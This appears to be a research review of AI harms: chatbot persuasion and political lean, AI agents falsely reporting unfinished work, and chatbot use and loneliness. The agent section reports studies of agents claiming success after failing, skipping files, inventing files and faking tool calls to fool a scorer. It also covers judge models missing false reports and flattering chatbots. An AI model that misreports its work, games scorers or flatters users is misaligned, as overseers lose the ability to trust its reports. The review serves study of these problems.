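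The evidence for an unprompted political lean is weaker, partly because results depend on how researchers test for it. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes simulated conversations between pairs of AI agents with assigned opinions. The agents often drifted away from those opinions, mostly from conservative positions towards liberal ones. The same models showed much less of a lean when asked direct one-off questions, so a company that tests its chatbot with a questionnaire could miss a lean that appears after several exchanges. But an AI agent giving up its assigned opinion doesn't show that a person would change theirs, and several of the models, such as Llama 3.1, are now old.

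Other experiments have tested whether slanted presentation alone can sway people. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people used a chatbot to help them decide whether to change US defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the question around particular values made significantly different budget choices from those who used a neutral version. However, the researchers had supplied the framing and tested only one policy.

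The experiment closest to everyday use involved history questions. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports that summaries by popular chatbots shifted readers' social and political opinions even though the questions were neutral and the facts correct. According to AlphaGalileo's press release *AI's hidden bias*, the researchers attribute this to biases that models acquire in training and that subtly affect how they tell a story.

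A political lean is not always a fault, because an accurate chatbot will seem to favour a party when the evidence supports that party's position. Anyone who alleges bias on a factual question should therefore compare the answers with the best evidence, not the midpoint between two parties. Questions of value have no such standard, so a consistent tilt across thousands of answers is harder to justify.

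### Whether ordinary users have shifted

Some evidence on purchases comes from real users. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) tracked what people did online after an AI assistant recommended a brand they had no recent recorded contact with. The share who went on to find the brand's own website rose by 2.4 percentage points, and the share with some retail activity involving the brand rose by 1.0 point (confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). When the assistant mentioned a brand without recommending it, the increases were 1.1 and 0.3 points.

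Because these recommendations were not assigned at random, some of the website visits that followed might have happened anyway. A woman who asks an assistant about running shoes, for example, may already have a brand in mind and steer the conversation towards it. The study uses several controls but acknowledges that it cannot fully rule out a sudden interest in one brand during the session. Its figures also measure influence in general, including harmless influence such as a recommendation that leads someone to a shoe that fits.

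The experiments above on political opinions measured people whom researchers had recruited and assigned to a conversation or a text. They do not establish how far everyday chatbot use has shifted the public's views.

There are good reasons to think the effect is small. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, paid participants discussed a policy for a median of 14 minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. Few people would choose to do this, and both teams led by Hackenburg acknowledge that such conversations may be hard to reproduce outside a survey. Even under those favourable conditions, less than two points of the effect remained after ten months. Ordinary users also hear differing views from friends, newspapers and campaigns.

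Some of these changes in opinion will be towards the truth. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants gave up economic misconceptions, and earlier research they cite found that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which conversational AI raised political knowledge as effectively as internet searches did. Someone who would otherwise have relied on a misleading leaflet may well end up better informed. But other research cited in these papers found that AI can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

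A small average effect could still matter if it always favored the same side. Suppose a third of voters ask a chatbot about an election, and it leads one in a hundred of those voters to switch from one main party to the other. The gap between the parties would change by about two-thirds of a percentage point, enough to decide a very close race. If several popular chatbots favored different parties, their effects might largely cancel out. Either way, a voter who switched would probably say she had thought it over and changed her mind.

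## Agents that report work they did not do

An agent's false report is wrong about something definite, such as whether it opened a file or whether a refund went through, while a slanted answer can be accurate in every sentence. Someone with the right records can prove the report false, but users seldom look at those records because they delegated the work so they wouldn't have to follow it.

### One delegated task

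Suppose the bookkeeper with 200 invoices tells an agent to enter them all into the accounts and check each amount against the original document. The agent acts by making tool calls, which are commands to other software. It lists the files in a folder, opens an invoice, writes a row in the accounts, and repeats. The program that runs the agent logs each call and its result. The condition of the accounts when the agent stops is the end state. The agent then writes a final report stating that it has entered and checked all 200 invoices.

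The report could be wrong for several reasons, and the bookkeeper would read the same sentence in each case. The accounting software may have rejected 20 rows with an error message that the agent did not act on. The software may have confirmed 20 rows and then failed to save them, in which case nothing in the agent's log looks wrong. Or the agent may have entered all 200 rows but copied the amounts from a summary sheet without opening the invoices.

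Agents' reports leave out most of their actions even when nothing has gone wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with their action logs in over 5,000 real coding sessions. The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A report should be shorter than the log, but the amount it omits gives little warning of trouble. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

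Some claims had no basis in the log. In one report, the agent said that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. In another, the agent said it had opened a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the log contained no command that would have created one.

### False success and overclaiming

An agent reports a false success when it claims to have completed a task but the end state contradicts the claim. It overclaims when it reports work, such as reading files, that its record of actions does not support. Either can occur without the other.

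*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to an online repository and reported "Done". The agent had taken all those steps, but its report was a false success because the pull request it was supposed to update was tracking a different branch in a different copy of the repository, so the changes never reached it. An agent can also overclaim when its output is correct. The bookkeeper's agent would do this if all 200 rows were right but it had never opened the invoices it said it had checked.

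Someone has to inspect the accounts, the repository or the bank's records to find a false success. They can find overclaiming by comparing the agent's report with its action log, without knowing the right answer. Inspecting the accounts would not expose the agent that skipped the invoices, and the log might show nothing wrong if the accounting software confirmed rows that it then lost.

### Reviews that skipped files

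*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured overclaiming with a set of tests called OverclaimBench. The researchers gave agents built on 12 models five review tasks of 100 to 519 files each, such as auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. They did not break any tools or pressure the agents, and they asked each agent how it had scoped its review. Eight of the models ran in their developers' own command-line products.

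The team counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool call's results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The table shows five of the models. Its last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs.

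| Model | Runs that left a file unread | Claimed a complete review | Did not disclose the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Grok-4.6 looks the most honest of these models if only explicit false claims count, but it usually did not disclose that its review was incomplete. Someone who asked for a full review will probably take that silence to mean they got one.

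To test whether the skipped files mattered, the team planted one to four defects in each task, such as code that stores customers' full card numbers. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that something remained to be checked. These groups mix different models and tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate of how many defects agents miss because they skip files. In a more direct comparison, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

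In another experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents (additional agents working under the main one) or forbade it. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The team concludes that delegation does not make reporting more honest. By these figures, though, misleading reports fell from about 46% of all reviews to about 31%, so a user would still be better off with delegation.

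The rates do not describe ordinary use, since the team designed the tasks to demand thoroughness. They did so partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Failures announced as successes

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used results from AppWorld to study agents that report success after failing a task. In this benchmark, agents do chores such as shopping and paying friends in simulated apps. The agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, and a program then checks the state of the apps. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failures (75.8%).

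This is a share of failed tasks only. Advani excluded two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished, and runs that stopped without writing anything. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old, but newer agents also often claim to have completed tasks they failed. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, found that one agent claimed completion in 64 of its 71 failures. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), where models controlled simulated robot arms, Claude Opus 5.5 claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 70.9%.

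Rates vary widely with the model and the task. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, three agents claimed success in only 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. In the simulated customer-service conversations that Advani also examined, the share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

A user who has just received a report of success needs to know what share of such reports are false. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, that share was 26.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21.8% for GPT-6 Astra. It differs from the share of failures that an agent reports as successes, because an agent that seldom fails could misreport a large share of its failures and still be right nearly every time it reports success.

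### Why a second model may not notice

A company might have another language model read the transcripts and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on the customer-service conversations. He scored each judge by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full specification of what the agent should have done. The judges tended to treat confident closing language, which is common in false successes, as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

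On AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, the best judge scored 0.54. Judges saw only the list of calls and could not check the resulting state, and they seemed to take a long series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished the job. But a simple statistical classifier trained on examples with known outcomes scored 0.95 on the same kind of list, so the lists did contain useful clues.

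Advani also reports that, when each method flagged a tenth of the customer-service conversations, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is biased against the judge. The paper's precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test cases but about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its cases could have caught at most about 22% of the false successes.

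The classifier also scored no better than 0.70 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. So a company would need to establish the true outcome of some tasks in its own business before it could train a classifier.

### Invented files and undisclosed substitutes

An agent may also do something nobody asked for and leave it out of the report. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that they had made impossible to complete as instructed, for example by disabling the file-reading tool. They call it upward deception when an agent's report to its user makes its work look more successful than it was. They counted an agent as honest if it disclosed that it had guessed or made something up.

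With the reading tool disabled, agents answered without disclosing the problem in 62.5% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. In another set of tasks, the agent could not open the requested file, but a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder. Agents answered from the substitute without saying so in 54% of cases on average. When asked for a document that did not exist online, agents invented one and saved it under the requested name in 45% of cases, without any indication that it was made up.

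A file that an agent makes up can do more damage than a made-up sentence in its reply, because the file stays on the user's computer after the conversation ends. A colleague who opens a made-up medical record a month later won't have the transcript, so she may not realize the record is fake.

Agents may also leave unrequested or destructive actions out of their reports. In the coding sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, about 0.3% of actions matched a list of commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Agents may be more likely to mention a deletion than a routine file search, but a report that covers one action in eleven could easily omit the deletion.

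### What developers catch for themselves

Researchers chose the tasks in the benchmarks above, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions. It used a language model to find episodes in which the developer corrected or objected to the agent. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. In one typical case, the agent says a feature works and the developer replies that it still fails.

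Tang and colleagues' figure does not measure how many sessions contained a false report or how many reports were false. The data omit episodes in which the developer believed a false report or fixed the problem without saying so. Programmers are also better able than most users to notice a false report. A bookkeeper, for example, may not find 20 missing invoices until a supplier asks for payment.

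In another 10.2% of episodes, the agent did more than the developer had asked, for instance by changing code in response to a question about it. Damage that was hard to reverse was rare, with 11 cases. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

The overall rate of episodes fell over time, but the share that involved inaccurate reports rose. This increase may come partly from a shift toward command-line sessions, which mostly took place late in the study and had inaccurate reports in 26.7% of episodes, compared with 20.4% in code editors. The rise was not statistically significant within either setting.

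The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has counted nearly 700 incidents of AI misbehaviour that people posted on X. Like a complaint file, the count includes only what somebody noticed and chose to report. It shows that such incidents happen outside laboratories, but it could grow because more people are using agents or are interested in posting about them, as much as because agents are behaving worse. A security review that skipped 40 files would rarely be counted, because its reader would be unlikely to notice the omission.

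### Possible causes

Training may reward reports that look complete. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, and according to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed these to graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits to skipping files may score worse than an agent that claims to have read them all, and training would then discourage honesty. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents that claimed to have finished nearly always had, so training never distinguished finishing from claiming to finish. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

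Lost context, where an agent no longer has access to earlier instructions or results, seems to explain less than one might expect. In OverclaimBench, each proprietary model could handle all the files for a task at once. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all episodes to lost context, although they could not determine a cause for almost half of the inaccurate reports.

Bai and colleagues' robot experiments suggest that agents often do not check the end state. Claude Opus 5.5 made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and GPT-6 Astra made 92.1% of its false claims that way. The agents usually already had evidence of the failure. A fresh model shown only the last camera images the agent had received recognised 70.2% of the failures for Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

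Instructions that require an answer in a fixed format can make agents more likely to hide failures. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks had such a requirement, such as choosing one option from a list. When the researchers removed it, the share of cases in which GLM-4.5 hid its failure fell from 87.5% to 52.5%, and two other models also improved. Companies often require fixed formats so that other software can read the answer, but a format with no way to report a problem, such as a file that would not open, encourages the agent to guess.

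### What is known about intent

These measurements do not show that agents mean to mislead. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but their definition requires only a mismatch between an agent's report and its actions. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls the same behaviour "unfaithfulness" to avoid implying intent.

Some logs do show that the agent had evidence against its own report. In one of Guo and colleagues' cases, an agent looked up the dose of a blood-thinning drug, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. But the robot experiments suggest that a model can have evidence of failure and not take it into account, so the log alone is not enough to tell whether the agent was concealing anything.

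An incident in 2026 is harder to explain as carelessness. Agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected a scorer to read the transcripts and had tried ways of tampering with those transcripts. But they were trying to deceive a scorer in a test, and a model may behave differently with a user.

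### What developers have improved

OpenAI has had some success training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 always disclosed that it had not obtained a nonexistent document, while the other ten models failed to disclose this in 42.5% to 82.5% of cases. But GPT-5 still concealed that its reading tool was broken in 62.5% of cases. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have taught these models to admit that a task is impossible without teaching them to admit that they stopped halfway through a tedious one.

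Plain instructions also reduce concealed failures. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any problem, the rate of concealed failure fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. Xu and colleagues trained a monitor that uses a model's internal activity to estimate how likely its report is to be unfaithful. When the estimated risk was high, the system prompted the agent to review its history. This reduced unfaithful reports by 40.6% on average, though only in three small open models.

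Developers have also begun to look for the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI now discuss false claims of completion in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing.

### Checks that do not rely on the report

A program can compare the end state with what the task required. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives the conditions for entering an invoice, which are that the row exists and that its invoice number and amount are right. A program that tested only whether the row existed would accept one with the wrong amount. If the database takes a few seconds to update, a check that runs too early will raise a false alarm. The main drawback of this method is that somebody who understands the work has to write the conditions for every type of task.

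End-state checks can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examines programs that score simulated robots and stop as soon as their condition is met. A robot can get credit because an object passed briefly through the right position. Such programs can also reject a finished task because the robot reached the goal in a way the programmer had not anticipated.

Checking each step does not prevent most false claims of completion either. When Bai and colleagues told agents which of their grasps and placements had failed, the share of failed attempts that the agents reported as complete fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. With automatic retries it fell to 75.0%, but the agents did not complete more tasks.

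Action records are easier to use because nobody has to define success. But matching claims with actions is laborious, and language models do it too leniently. In a sample of 99 claims from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, the model marked 67% as supported by the log, while a human reader marked 36%. The agent also must not be able to tamper with the log, as the faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident show.

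When no program can define success, as in a review of contracts, testers can plant known defects in the material and count how many the agent reports. The defects must be detectable, so Smyth and colleagues first checked that a model given only the relevant files would report each one, and would no longer report it once they had fixed it.

An agent that skips some contracts is less likely to pass the test if the firm plants more faults. Suppose the agent reads a random two-thirds of the contracts and notices every fault in those it reads. If the firm plants three faults in different contracts, the agent has about a 30% chance of finding them all and appearing thorough. With ten faults, the chance is below 2%. The firm would have to keep the faults secret from the agent and remove them all afterwards, and the test would provide little evidence about kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.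 Smyth and colleagues do not publish their test files, because future models might learn the faults in training.

When an agent writes a memo on whether to open a shop in another city, nobody can write a program that recognises the right recommendation. Planting errors in the agent's sources would test only how carefully it read them. An expert could open some of those sources and redo part of the analysis, but this would use up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

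## Emotional reliance and loneliness among regular users

No record shows whether a person has grown lonelier since she started talking to a chatbot. Suppose a woman moves for work to a city where she knows nobody. She chats with an assistant most evenings, finds it kind, and sometimes gives it a thumbs-up. Six months later, she still has no friends nearby. She looks like an ideal customer to the developer because she comes back often and never complains.

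The usage log of a lonely woman who regularly talks to a chatbot would look the same under three different explanations. The chatbot may have filled evenings when she would otherwise have met people. She may have turned to it because she was already lonely, in which case it may have done her no harm. Or her job may keep her at work until ten, which makes her lonely and leaves her with nobody but a chatbot to talk to.

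Heavy users of a chatbot may be lonelier than light users only because lonely people use it more, so comparing the two groups does not show whether the chatbot causes loneliness. In an invented example, 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 users were lonely before they first opened it. Of these, 100 become heavy users, and so do 100 of the other 800. Half of the heavy users are then lonely, compared with one in eight of the light users, although the chatbot has not changed how anyone feels. Even if it had relieved 20 of the heavy users of their loneliness, 40% of heavy users would still be lonely, and the company might conclude that a helpful product was harmful.

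AI companions are chatbots that companies offer as friends or partners. In interviews with 18 users, participants often said they had turned to these chatbots during periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown, according to Aalto University.

Emotional reliance, or depending too heavily on a chatbot for comfort or company, is just as hard to see. A reviewer can flag a user who asks for reassurance dozens of times, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude conversations, but the transcript doesn't show whether she would otherwise have called a friend.

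### Surveys taken at one moment

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. It measured depression, which overlaps with loneliness but is distinct from it. Among people who used AI at least daily, 32% had symptoms of at least moderate depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and similar traits, people who used AI once a day scored about 1.1 points higher than non-users on a 27-point depression scale. Those who used it several times a day scored about 0.9 points higher than non-users, so there was no sign that symptoms kept rising with use. Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not.

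The team says its results fit AI use causing depression and depression causing AI use equally well. In a later paper, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), it tried to separate the two by analysing repeated surveys as if they came from a trial. It compared frequent users' later symptoms with those of otherwise similar people. Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower at follow-up, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. That interval excludes a harmful effect as large as the gap of about one point in the bigger survey, although the two studies defined frequent use differently. The main weakness is that only 16.3% of the original participants returned.

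What people use AI for may also be a poor guide to their mental health. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between overall frequency of use and depressive symptoms. Using AI for company had a very weak association with symptoms (a standardised coefficient of 0.04), as did using it for help with writing (0.06) or programming (0.06). The association with writing may exist because students who are struggling need more help with their essays.

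### Which came first

Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least show whether loneliness or use of AI for companionship changed first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn repeatedly surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. Their findings about which change came first depended on how they measured loneliness.

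When emotional isolation was measured with a single question, people who increased their use of chatbots for company tended to feel more isolated later, and isolation also predicted later chatbot use. Folk told 404 Media in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* that both effects were small and about the same size. When social connection was measured more broadly, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

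Chatbot use may affect how isolated people feel without causing them to lose relationships. Alternatively, the broader measure, which was also the more stable one, may change too slowly for an effect to show within a year. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it describes its analyses as exploratory.

Even a clear order of events would not prove causation. A man whose marriage is failing might start confiding in a chatbot in March and feel much lonelier in June, after his wife has left. Other changes in people's lives could drive both chatbot use and loneliness, which is why Folk warned against calling the pattern a spiral.

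### Heavy use inside a randomised trial

The MIT Media Lab's four-week trial of ChatGPT is often cited as evidence that heavy use makes people lonely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 981 people were randomly assigned to one of nine conditions. Each condition combined a way of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). Participants were supposed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

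Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for emotional dependence on it and for problematic use. These differences remained after the team adjusted for participants' starting scores.

The trial randomly assigned who got a voice and who got personal topics, but participants chose how many minutes to spend, so it does not establish that longer use caused loneliness. Somebody who fell out with a close friend in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for longer and finished the month lonelier, regardless of any effect ChatGPT had. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day cannot correct for events later in the trial.

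The randomly assigned conditions made very little difference to loneliness. Voice users were slightly less lonely than text users, and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, with coefficients of 0.04 or less. The analysis also controlled for daily use, which the conditions themselves affected. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice 6.2. At six minutes a day, for example, the analysis compares unusually keen text users with typical users of the expressive voice, which partly undoes the random assignment.

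Overall, participants became slightly less lonely over the month. Since they all used a chatbot, the change might have had more to do with holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

A companion analysis by Phang and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, examined over 3 million conversations. As Perlis and colleagues summarise it, some people with prolonged daily use showed signs of dependence and reduced social contact, while briefer use was associated with better well-being. The much larger sample doesn't establish whether usage caused these differences, because these users also chose how much to talk.

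### Giving people a chatbot

In a University of British Columbia trial, researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, UBC, 2026). Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others chatted with "Sam", a bot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

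Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer they didn't know, and by about 2% both among those who texted a chatbot called Sam and among those who kept a journal, 404 Media reports. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, said the team had expected Sam to do about as well as the peer. Sam improved students' mood compared with journaling, and its messages expressed more empathy than the peers' messages. But students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and the researchers suspect that giving support matters as well as receiving it.

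The human pairs had some advantages beyond texting with a person. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that they met briefly in person before texting. A classmate can also invite you to a study group, and a third of the pairs exchanged contact details at the end. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so the results may not apply well to people who are.

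The results suggest that a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces. A student who talks to the chatbot Sam instead of texting a classmate is worse off, while one who talks to it instead of writing a line in a diary ends up about as lonely as before.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found no overall harm. The study randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games. Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. A simple comparison of two groups this small would usually miss a difference of less than about 0.3 standard deviations, although repeated surveys make small differences somewhat easier to detect. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect, but the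 study could have missed a small one.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. The measure recorded only the size of the effect, so a participant who said Replika had greatly helped her relationship with her sister scored the same as one who said it had greatly harmed it.

Other research is more favourable to chatbots. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes work by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions eased loneliness as much as interaction with people did. Li told 404 Media that people do feel less lonely if you ask them right after a conversation. Timing probably explains only part of the disagreement, because De Freitas's team also collected data over a longer period.

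### Changing the chatbot's manner

Two larger trials gave nearly all participants a chatbot but varied how it behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

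After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with a warm version felt about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. A developer that chose a version by its first-day ratings would overestimate how much people would keep enjoying the warm ones and miss their growing attachment.

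Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their sadness at parting grew while their liking for the chatbot fell. Ratings fluctuate, so some people would fit this pattern by chance. The sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. The difference between randomly assigned groups is more informative than the 23% figure. Talking to a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one produced about one additional case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters.

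None of this measurably affected participants' health over the month. The warm and cold groups had the same emotional health on average (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which combined loneliness with social contact, was slightly better with the warm versions, by 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are consistent only with small average effects.

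Participants assigned to discuss emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they fared about the same as people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, and the politics group did better than both. The emotional group may therefore have missed out on a benefit without being directly harmed. This explanation is tentative because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

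*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Most participants had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a chatbot that was flattering, neutral or challenging. Those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, though they spent just as much time with other people.

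The team proposes that flattery raises the standard by which users judge their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. In the flattering group, the difference was 0.13 points.

Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though, and three of the trial's four main outcomes, including how well participants felt other people understood them, did not differ significantly between the flattering and neutral groups. The fourth did differ, with the flattering group coming closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for personal advice. The researchers also deliberately chose dilemmas in which flattery could do harm because the user's plan was questionable, such as ending a friendship. Such situations may be less common in everyday conversations.

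Users would probably not complain about the flattering version. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best.

### Two weeks without AI

The trials above mostly tested conversations the researchers had arranged. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from people who already used it. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

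The table shows how the 14-day group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations. The first five rows cover the two-week period, and the rest come from a survey two weeks after it ended.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
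| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness, two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Mood, two weeks later | +0.08 | No |
| General well-being, two weeks later | +0.07 | No |

Mood and general well-being did not differ significantly during the two weeks either.

Few of these participants had been using AI for company. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. A classifier that searched their logs for emotional reliance would have found almost nothing. If AI use had made them lonelier, it probably did so by replacing small exchanges with other people. Some participants said that during the two weeks they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Usage logs don't record the conversations like these that users would have had if they hadn't asked an AI.

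This explanation is plausible but not well established. Only 7.7% of the written answers from the 14-day group explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42.3% described little or no change in social life. Other participants said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations.

Time spent with AI each day did not predict who benefited from giving it up, but loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. If that pattern is real, a company that looked for harm only among people with the most daily use would be checking the wrong users.

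The main result warrants caution for several reasons. The reported p-value implies that the true reduction in loneliness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers planned the sample to detect effects of at least 0.3, and when a study is small for the effect it is measuring, statistically significant estimates tend to be too high. Participants also knew how long they were giving up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. Those who complied for 14 days earned an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for one day.

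The one-day group also lost more participants. By the end of the two weeks, 74.3% of that group remained, compared with 85.9% of the 14-day group. The later survey reached 442 people, 66% of the one-day group and 76% of the 14-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would make giving up AI look better than it was. To account for the whole difference in the later survey, those who left would need to have been almost half a standard deviation less lonely than those who stayed, with no similar pattern in the 14-day group. That seems unlikely, but a weaker pattern could account for part of the result. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates for the end of the two weeks after adjusting for dropout, though such adjustments correct only for traits the researchers measured.

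It is also unclear why the difference in loneliness lasted. People in the 14-day group said they were still using AI less, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups' use did not differ significantly.

### Comfort, averages and rare cases

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. It would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness, a change of less than a tenth of a point on the four-point scale that Fang and colleagues used. Hardly anyone would notice such a change in themselves, and nobody would write to a developer about it. But it could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

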